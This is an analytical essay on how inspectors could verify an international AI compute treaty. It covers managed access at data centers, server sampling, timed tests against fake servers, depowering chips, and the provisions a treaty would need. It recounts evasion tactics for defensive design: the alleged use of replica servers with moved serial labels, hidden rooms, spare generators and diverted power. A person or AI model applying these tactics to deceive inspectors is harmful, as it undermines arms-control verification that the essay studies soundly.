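Inspected sites hold secrets that are irrelevant to the agreement. Managed access means rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host protects those secrets. During a challenge inspection, the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off data displays. The host may also have inspectors pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation.

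Most of these measures would work in a data center, except for logging off the computers when inspectors have come to find out what those computers were doing. Treaty inspectors have no established procedure for data centers, so the first procedure would have to combine the chemical inspection rules with published ideas about AI.

### Agreeing on the question and checking the building

The visit starts with written questions. The team could ask whether all 12,500 registered servers are present and whether any link between pods exceeds the agreed cap. A broader question, such as "Is this site complying?", would justify looking at anything. Inspectors can answer the two specific questions without seeing models, data or code, which Baker and colleagues single out as the information that verification must protect. They don't need customers' names either. Governments could draft the questions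 years in advance, so that after a failure the team leader and the host would only have to fill in the details of the site.

Next, the inspectors compare the building with its plan. They measure the outside walls and the rooms inside, and a large difference between the two suggests a space that the plan leaves out. The host can fairly conceal its guards' routes and the weak points of its alarm system, and it may have a room for military work.

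Data centers with valuable chips may already have strict visitor rules. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls, published security conditions for companies seeking standing approval to install advanced AI chips abroad. The conditions banned windows in server areas and barred people who had worked for the Chinese government from unescorted access. The bureau has since said it will not enforce the rule containing these conditions, but a Chinese inspector in an American data center would probably face similar precautions.

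Escorts would address most concerns about secrecy. If the host keeps a room closed, inspectors can check its electricity supply instead. A server with eight H100s draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a room with a 100-kilowatt supply can run only about ten of them, or 80 chips. Inspectors could examine the cable outside the door and leave a meter on it. They would also need to check around, above and below the room for a second cable.

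### Among the servers

The host may not want inspectors to learn which customer uses which rack. It can give the servers arbitrary numbers and hand the inspectors a hash of the full list before sampling, so that it can't renumber the servers afterwards. Both sides then contribute to the random numbers that select the sample, and the inspectors walk to the chosen servers immediately.

Exemptions from the draw are riskier. If the host may exempt 5 percent of 12,500 servers, it can keep 625 out of the sample, five times the 125 bad servers that the sample of 295 was meant to detect. The host could put every bad server in that group, and inspectors could check all the others and find nothing wrong. Every exempt rack therefore needs some other check, such as its own power meter.

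Before anyone opens a server chosen for inspection, the operator moves the customer's work to another machine, removes the disks and cuts the power, which clears the working memory. A technician employed by the host then opens the case while the inspectors watch. The manufacturer may still want to hide the layout of the chip or circuit board from competitors. A computer that both sides have examined could compare a photograph of the board with a reference image and report only whether they match. If they don't match, someone has to look at the board. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The same arrangement would fit here.

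A full wiring plan would show how a developer connects chips for its largest training runs, and it would help a saboteur by showing where the main fibers run. But to check a bandwidth cap, inspectors need to see only the links that leave each pod. The host can screen off the rest while the inspectors follow each exposed cable to its switch and measure the link's speed.

Power readings are harder to manage, because the same reading can reveal both a violation and a secret. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, so a site's power draw can rise and fall with each step. That regular pulse is a useful sign of training. It also helps an inspector to estimate the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which gives:

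parameters × tokens per step ≈ (chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds per step) ÷ 6

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 H100s. With the step time and chip speed used earlier, the right-hand side is about 6.6 × 10¹⁸. An inspector who guessed that each step used 16 million tokens would estimate 413 billion parameters, about 2% above the true 405 billion. Meta published its model's parameter count, but a developer with a secret model might badly want to hide that figure.

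A meter that reported only 15-minute averages would hide the pulse by averaging over about 145 steps, but inspectors would then lose their sign of training. An instrument could instead report only whether a regular pulse was present, but both states would have to trust it soon after learning that their trust in the chips had been misplaced.

### Seals, interviews and disputes

A host may suspect that the seals and cameras inspectors leave behind contain listening devices. Inspectors could bring 20 electronic seals and let the host choose ten at random to take apart. If three of the 20 contained a microphone, the host would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one. The inspectors would keep the other ten in sight and fit them the same day, so that the host could not alter them. The host would need the right to break a seal in an emergency, as long as it reported the break at once.

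The host's presence at interviews can protect secrets, but it can also intimidate witnesses. A company can fairly keep its training methods confidential, so its lawyer could see the questions in advance, strike out some of them and then wait outside. The inspectors would choose whom to interview, ask each person the same questions separately and record every question the lawyer struck out.

Before the inspectors leave, they and the host write down what they disagree about. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors in an audit without influencing its conclusions. Under a similar rule, a host could correct a misread serial number but could not remove a refusal to cooperate from the record. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define such a refusal as a procedural violation in itself. Inspectors who were kept out of a room could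 then report a violation even if they never learned what was inside.

### How reassurance can expose a weakness

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this conflict between openness and security is the main obstacle to arms control in general. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. If no level of access satisfies one side and is safe for the other, they may fail to reach an agreement that would have benefited both.

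A data center's weak points include its power lines, cooling equipment and network cables. An inspector who checks a building for a hidden electricity supply also learns where its known supply could be cut. Iran has a similar concern about the confidentiality of nuclear inspections.

Daley builds on this argument, claiming that in AI, easing one of the familiar problems of verification can worsen another. More access gives inspectors more assurance but reveals more of the host's secrets. Shielding those secrets leaves more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can cite to demand still more access. Better AI analysis extracts more from the same data, including information the host never meant to disclose. For instance, a better program for analyzing power readings might recognize disguised training more often but also estimate a model's size more accurately. The host might then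 agree only to coarser readings, which could leave the inspectors no better off.

The claim rests on the history of arms control, which Daley applies to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. It is most convincing for measurements of computation, where the evidence and the secrets come from the same data. It applies less well to hardware, because a seal that is harder to forge gives inspectors more assurance without revealing anything more about the host.

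A surge of inspections would make the conflict worse, because states would often have chosen attestation to avoid visitors. A visitor sees and remembers more than the facts a signed statement is designed to contain. The joint secretariat in Daley's hypothetical agreement would normally rely on narrowly defined records. If those became worthless, it would have to ask for access to every large data center. Each host would then have to admit people it had negotiated to keep out, when it had less reason than usual to trust the other side.

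The exposure also grows with each site inspected. Inspectors learn how each building gets its electricity, and after visiting 25 buildings in a few weeks they could work out which substations and fiber routes a country's whole AI industry depends on. A treaty could reduce this risk by assigning different inspectors to different regions and keeping their detailed notes at the sites.

#### Evidence that shielding works

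Inspectors have often answered narrow questions without learning related secrets. Under New START, the host could cover a missile's warheads before inspectors counted them, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not how they were designed. Chemical companies have valuable recipes to protect, yet Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe routine monitoring that reaches further into private industry than anyone had contemplated before.

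Practice challenge inspections also offer some evidence that hosts can protect secrets, but weaker evidence that inspectors can catch cheats. The countries that had rehearsed the procedure by 2002, such as India and the United States, all stayed in the treaty, which suggests that they thought they could protect their secrets during a real inspection. But a government that rehearses an inspection usually wants it to succeed, and governments seem to have published little about whether the teams could have found something that a hostile host had hidden.

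Inspectors can count warheads under covers that hide their design. They could count chips and cables in a data center the same way, but they would have to read the code itself to tell whether a training run is permitted.

### Checking AI chips abroad

Protecting secrets is of little use if the host shows inspectors fake equipment. US export-control officers, who already check some AI chips abroad, have to consider that possibility. Most of their visits, known as end-use checks, take place after the goods have arrived. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the procedure. A specialist picks out risky shipments from shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports. An officer visits the buyer to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as intended. The specialist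 then recommends a rating of "favorable", "unfavorable" or "unverified". "Unverified" covers visits where the officer could not get in or find the goods. A treaty inspectorate could use the same rating for a room that the host refused to open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, and the bureau gives no separate figure for AI chips. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates made about 88 percent of the checks. The bureau had 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If 12 officers made those checks, each averaged about 135 a year, or more than one every two working days. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a shipment is present but has little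 time to examine thousands of servers.

The staff is growing from this very low base. Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, told Congress in July in *FY27 BIS Budget* that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Kessler called the bureau's enforcement officials "overburdened", with more cases and leads than they could handle. At the 20 people per site estimated earlier, 65 could staff only three data centers around the clock.

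In fiscal year 2024 the bureau checked 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, roughly one in 10,000. It concentrates on risky shipments, so that share understates its chance of finding a violation. Poor follow-up is more troubling. Of 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong from 2020 to 2024, the inspector general found 99 still open in the bureau's records, including 23 that officers had never made. The bureau's managers did not know this until the audit. For 13 unsatisfactory checks, staff had not put the Chinese companies on a watch list. A surge would produce far more reports in a few weeks, so an inspectorate would need enough analysts to handle them, as well as enough inspectors.

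### The dummy servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send restricted AI servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American manufacturer Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The servers came from Super Micro, which is not a defendant. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their final user. Prosecutors say that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

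The manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the equipment. Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers at places where the buyer was supposedly storing the real ones. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded.

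Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The article attributes the details about the dummy servers to the indictment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

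*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes further allegations that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-center space for all the servers. If so, the people under inspection influenced who the auditor was, what the auditor saw and what the documents showed. A treaty should let the host decide how to shield its secrets, but the inspectorate should choose its own staff and the servers they examine.

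If private traders could plan a deception on this scale, a government could probably do better. It could make more convincing replicas and control the warehouse, the cameras and the police.

#### Testing a server instead of counting it

An inspector who counted the boxes in that warehouse would have included the replicas, and checking serial numbers would not have helped because somebody had moved the stickers. A better check is to open a few boxes at random and run a computation on the servers. Even if only half the servers were dummies, testing five would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one.

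The test can measure speed instead of relying on the chip's signed identity. The inspector disconnects the server from the network, so that no distant computer can help, and supplies fresh random numbers. All eight chips then multiply large tables built from those numbers. Multiplying two tables with 16,384 rows and columns takes about 8.8 × 10¹² operations. At the speed assumed earlier, an H100 would finish 10,000 such multiplications in just under four minutes. NVIDIA's older A100 has about a third of the theoretical speed and would need almost 12 minutes. The inspector can check a few results on a laptop, because checking a multiplication takes much less work than doing it.

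| Check | Reveals an empty replica? | Reveals older chips in a new case? | Reveals real servers borrowed for the day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | No | No | No |
| Read the serial numbers | Not if someone has moved the labels | Not if someone has moved the labels | Not if someone has moved the labels |
| Open the case | Yes | Probably | No |
| Run the timed test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visit every site on the same day | No | No | Yes, if the servers came from another declared site |

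The host can reasonably object to running foreign code on its machines. The two sides could publish the test program in advance, and the operator could remove the disks before the test and wipe the server afterwards. If these precautions lengthened each test from ten minutes to half an hour, testing 295 servers at each of 50 sites would take about 1,840 inspector-days instead of 615. Inspectors could save time by testing only 30 servers from each sample and opening the rest for a visual check. If one server in ten was a fake good enough to pass a visual check, those 30 tests would still have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

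## When inspectors cannot verify use: switching chips off, and what a treaty must arrange beforehand

A timed test shows that a server is genuine, but the operator can start a forbidden training run on it as soon as the inspectors leave. If inspectors cannot reliably tell what chips are computing, states can depower the chips, which means switching them off or disconnecting them. Inspectors then need only confirm that the chips stay off, which is easier than checking what they compute.

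Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft treaty, requires continuous verification at every declared site, using some mix of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip features and re-execution. If a technical body judges that these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must power the chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually verify that they stay off.

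If chips must stay off until inspectors can verify their use, a host that delays an inspection loses computing time. In a chemical challenge inspection, by contrast, a guilty host gains from every hour its officials spend arguing at the airport. The notes to the draft mention a domestic precedent in American meat plants, which may not slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are on site.

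The rule has a weak point in that each member of the coalition's executive council, initially just the United States and China, can veto the technical body's decisions. Either government could therefore apparently block an order to shut down its own data centers. In an emergency, the body's director-general can make some immediate 30-day changes to the limits on training, the size of clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but not to verification methods.

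### Why depowering is a last resort

Barnett considers what states might do if they no longer trusted the monitoring of their chips. They could let each other see everything the chips run. "As a last resort", they could power off or disconnect the chips and let inspectors from rival states check. Barnett puts this last because it would end the economic benefit of running existing AI models, which most proposals try to preserve. That benefit is also a reason to join the treaty. Under Article VII, a state may keep using its chips as long as others can verify how it uses them, and a shutdown would take this benefit away from states that have kept their promises.

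At $30,000 each, the chips at a 100,000-chip site cost $3 billion. If they stay useful for four years (an assumption), each day they are switched off wastes about $2 million. Switching off fifty such sites for a year would waste $37.5 billion, roughly 50 times the estimated cost of 1,000 inspectors. These rough estimates leave out the buildings and the value of the lost computing to customers.

A shutdown could also last a long time. Barnett classes the subversion of hardware monitoring as reversible, unlike the release of a dangerous model, so switching the chips off could be a temporary measure until better hardware arrives. But if replacement chips take two years to develop, the old ones would spend half their useful life switched off.

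Barnett also expects societies to depend more on AI as it spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. A government that could once have tolerated a shutdown might face strong public opposition to one a few years later. It might then accept weak verification instead, so the threat of depowering is credible only to the extent that the government is willing to accept the consequences.

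### How inspectors would check that chips are off

Scher and Thiergart describe two versions, unplugging a whole data center and unplugging particular chips or servers. For a whole building, they suggest checking the electricity it draws, accounting for its backup generators and perhaps using thermal imaging, since running chips give off heat. A practical procedure might look like this:

1. The operator saves its customers' data, shuts down the servers and opens the switches that supply each row.
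2. Inspectors lock and seal the switches, then do the same to the batteries and backup generators.
3. They put their own meters on the power lines entering the building, and cameras on the sealed switches and the equipment gate.
4. They return without notice to check the seals and walk along the rows with a thermal camera.

The seals and the meters would form an independent pair like those the IAEA uses on fuel casks.

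A power meter is much more useful when the chips are off. A site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers draws 125 megawatts when running, at 10 kilowatts per server. A meter accurate to 1 percent could miss 1.25 megawatts, enough for 1,000 chips. With the chips off, the building might still need 200 kilowatts for lights, alarms and pumps. Even if the host diverted all of that to computing, it could run only 160 chips, which would take about six months to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations.

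The host could bring in its own electricity. A one-megawatt diesel generator could run 100 servers, but it would burn roughly 6,000 liters of fuel a day, so a large tanker truck would have to pass the gate camera about every five days.

Moving the chips to a hidden building is probably a bigger risk, because servers that are already off are ready to load onto a truck. Inspectors would still have to watch the gate and recount the chips. The draft agreement treats broken chips as working ones until officials have certified their destruction, so a host could not explain a gap in a rack by claiming that it had scrapped the server.

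#### Why this needs fewer experts

Electricians and technicians can do almost all of this work. Nobody has to read code or judge whether a workload is permitted, so the inspectorate would not need engineers who have trained large models, who are scarce and whom a host might reject. The check also does not inherit the fault in the failed hardware or cryptographic checks, because inspectors can confirm that a cable carries no current without relying on a chip's signing key. And when a chip is off, inspectors cannot use its power pulses to estimate the size of a secret model.

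Military data centers are a harder case. Article VII would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, and depowering suits that limit because inspectors could check much of it from outside. But a military that relies on its chips may be even less willing to switch them off than to let foreigners see them.

#### How quickly a state could switch back on

The main weakness of depowering is that the host keeps the chips. If it breaks the seals and restarts the site, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 2.9 days. According to the draft agreement's own notes, leaving chips in existence gives other states less time to respond to an open violation. If states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

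Inspectors would at least know at once if the chips were switched back on. A jump from 200 kilowatts to 125 megawatts has no innocent explanation, whereas an odd power reading at a working site can have dozens. The meters would have to report continuously, and the other state would have to decide in advance what it would do in those three days.

### Steps short of a full shutdown

**Switching off part of a site.** The operator could keep its most important services running and disconnect the rest. Inspectors would have to confirm that the disconnected rows stay off. This is harder than checking a site that is fully switched off because the main meter no longer reads close to zero, so each row needs its own seal or meter. Scher and Thiergart suggest making it obvious that the chips are off, for example by taking them out of their racks and stacking them on a table.

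If nine-tenths of the chips are off, the host loses nine-tenths of its computing, but the remaining 10,000 chips could still complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A partial shutdown gives inspectors more time but does not prevent a violation. Limiting the site's electricity to a tenth would be less reliable than disconnecting servers, because chips often do more calculations per unit of energy when they run slowly.

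**Cutting the links between groups of chips.** Inspectors would confirm that each of the 128-chip pods described earlier has only its one slow link. The host would keep its text services but lose large training runs and much of its image and video work. The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that governments could securely remove the fast links between server racks with a year's preparation, but that this alone might not slow training much.

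Article VII also allows limits on a chip's speed and on the precision of its arithmetic. These limits would be poor substitutes for switching the chip off after an attestation failure if they depended on firmware.

Restricted links are also useless if the agreement prohibits using a dangerous model, because a single pod is more than enough to run one, no matter how slow its outside connection is.

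**Allowing only disclosed workloads.** The host keeps all its computing power but gives up its secrecy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes the most complete version, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They would question employees and could use AI agents to search the records. According to the article, companies already save logs of their experiments, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes.

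Its answer to the secrecy problem is that rival states can already steal much of this information by bribing employees and carrying out cyberattacks. That may be true, but a government could still refuse to give its rival information within a week that would otherwise take years to steal.

The proposal is stronger as a way to catch cheating. Faking the messages, code and purchases of a company with thousands of employees would be very difficult, and a leaked signing key would not make it easier. But the records of chip use come from the company's own systems, and a small state project could keep its work out of the company's files. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips are running the disclosed code and that no chips are missing from the records. This step needs more workload experts than any other, while switching chips off needs almost none.

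### One site under three arrangements

The example is a site with 100,000 chips in 12,500 servers. It keeps the earlier assumptions that two inspectors need ten minutes to check a server and that each round-the-clock post takes five people. The other assumptions are guesses:

- Two inspectors need 30 minutes to trace and seal the links of one pod, and the site has about 780 pods.
- They need 20 minutes to lock and seal one power feed. Each feed supplies 100 servers, so there are 125 feeds.
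- Half the site's computing goes to work that slow links would prevent.
- Inspectors staff four posts at a site in full operation, two at one with restricted links and one at a depowered site.

| | Full operation, code kept secret | Restricted links | Depowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the first visit | 12 inspector-days | About 110 inspector-days | About 22 inspector-days |
| Inspectors employed afterwards | 20 | 10 | 5 |
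| What they can be confident of | The chips are there, but their use is uncertain | No conventional training run across pods, with less confidence about reinforcement learning | The declared chips are off, apart from 160 at most |
| Computing lost | Almost none | About half | All of it, 2.4 million chip-hours a day |
| Value of idle chips | Close to zero | About $1 million a day | About $2 million a day |

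In all three arrangements, the first visit includes a check of 295 servers. No arrangement reveals what the chips did before the inspectors came or whether the state has other chips elsewhere.

Switching chips off would let a surge of inspectors cover more sites. An IAEA-sized inspectorate might release 69 inspectors, who could watch 13 depowered sites instead of three in full operation. If cameras and meters monitored the depowered sites continuously and two inspectors visited each site for a day twice a week, about 50 people could cover all 50 sites.

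A treaty could also combine the arrangements. All the chips would be switched off when the hardware check failed, and each pod would restart once inspectors had sealed its links. Ten teams of two could finish a site in about five working days, so its text services would be back in about a week. The idle chips would cost roughly $10 million to $15 million, which would give the host a strong incentive to help the inspectors work quickly. This arrangement would make sense only if the agreement still allowed states to run their existing models.

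### What has to exist before the failure

None of this would work if negotiations began only after the chips failed. The table lists eight provisions a treaty would need in advance, with the closest existing model for each.

| Provision | Obstacle it removes | Closest model | What the model lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger that accuses nobody | Governments' reluctance to accuse each other | Article VII of the draft agreement | Protection from a single state's veto |
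| Named and cleared reserves | Visa delays, rejected inspectors, too few experts | Inspector lists under the chemical convention and New START | Enough people for a surge |
| Site agreements | Days of talks about boundaries and access | Rules for declared chemical plants | Terms for code, cables and power |
| A baseline count | No trusted record to compare with | Article V of the draft agreement | A sure way to find chips sold earlier |
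| Stored equipment | Untested instruments, customs delays | The chemical convention's approved equipment | Instruments ready for a data center |
| Rehearsals | Procedures that fail on first use | Trial challenge inspections | A duty to practice a surge |
| Funding | Late payments, owners' losses | Assessed contributions in the draft agreement | An emergency fund |
| An end date | Fear that emergency access will become permanent | The 84-hour limit on a chemical challenge inspection | A limit on the whole surge |

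The draft agreement comes closest to a full set of advance arrangements, but it relies more on inspectors who are already on site than on sending in extra ones. Its procedure for challenge inspections would be hard to use between the two main powers, the United States and China. Access must follow within 24 hours of the council's decision, but that decision requires consensus, so each country could block an inspection on its own territory. The state under inspection must also approve the team.

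#### The count and the site agreements

Article V gives each state 120 days to register its clusters of AI chips and requires an update at least every 90 days. The register would cover the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Recording the links would greatly help a surge, because inspectors sent to cut the connections between pods would know which cables to look for. Baker and colleagues expect chips already in use to be a challenge, though they think many owners and locations could be verified retroactively. The longer states wait to start a register, the more chips will already be in use.

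Article V also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. It calls for states to avoid mixing AI chips with other computers, which would make the chips easier to switch off. Scher and Thiergart note that cutting power to a building that also runs important ordinary services would harm people who have nothing to do with AI. A site agreement should therefore record which power feeds supply those services. The draft leaves many such details to annexes that nobody has written.

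#### Equipment and rehearsals

An inspectorate could buy most of the equipment for depowering chips today, since meters, seals and cameras are ordinary products. The instruments for monitoring chips in use are much less advanced. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot system, which combines network taps and recomputation on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Much work remains between a working rack and a stockpile of devices for 50 data centers, so under a treaty signed soon, inspectors could have the equipment for depowering chips well before they have the equipment for monitoring chips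 in use.

Rehearsals would show whether the procedures work at full scale. Under the draft agreement's staged plan, the United States and China would test their protocols for verifying chip use before the limits take effect. Amodo cites a nuclear precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. A similar exercise for AI could cut power to one data center in each country for a weekend. It would cost each host about $4 million in idle computing at the rates above, and it would reveal forgotten generators, mislabeled switches and ordinary services that nobody knew were on the same circuit.

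The rehearsal should include an attempt to cheat. The host could hide a few running servers, and the inspectors would have to find them.

#### Money and an end date

The draft agreement would fund its regular budget through assessed contributions from the members of the executive council. States often pay such contributions late, as they do at the IAEA, and a surge of inspectors can't wait for the money. At the IAEA's cost per inspector, an emergency fund would need about €39 million to cover 250 inspectors at 50 depowered sites for three months, or about €155 million to cover 1,000 inspectors at working sites for the same period.

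Owners of idle chips would have a much larger claim, around $3 billion a month for 50 sites. According to the notes to the draft, moving chips into monitored buildings in the United States might require the government to pay for taking private property. Owners forced to switch off their chips might demand payment too. If a treaty did not settle who pays, the companies would have a strong reason to lobby against the shutdown just when the government had to order it.

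The end date has the least precedent of these provisions. Existing treaties limit single inspections, but a surge could last for years, and a host may refuse emergency access if it has no assurance that the access will end. If the treaty only set a fixed date, a state could stall until it passed. The 30-day limit on the director-general's emergency changes is a better starting point, since the measures lapse unless the council renews them. But on a council with only two members and a rule of consensus, either member could end the surge by refusing to renew it.

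A treaty could instead end the surge only when a replacement check had survived, say, six months of paid attempts to forge its results. Until then, any chips whose use inspectors could not verify would stay off. Both states would have a reason to fund the replacement, since neither could get its chips back by waiting.
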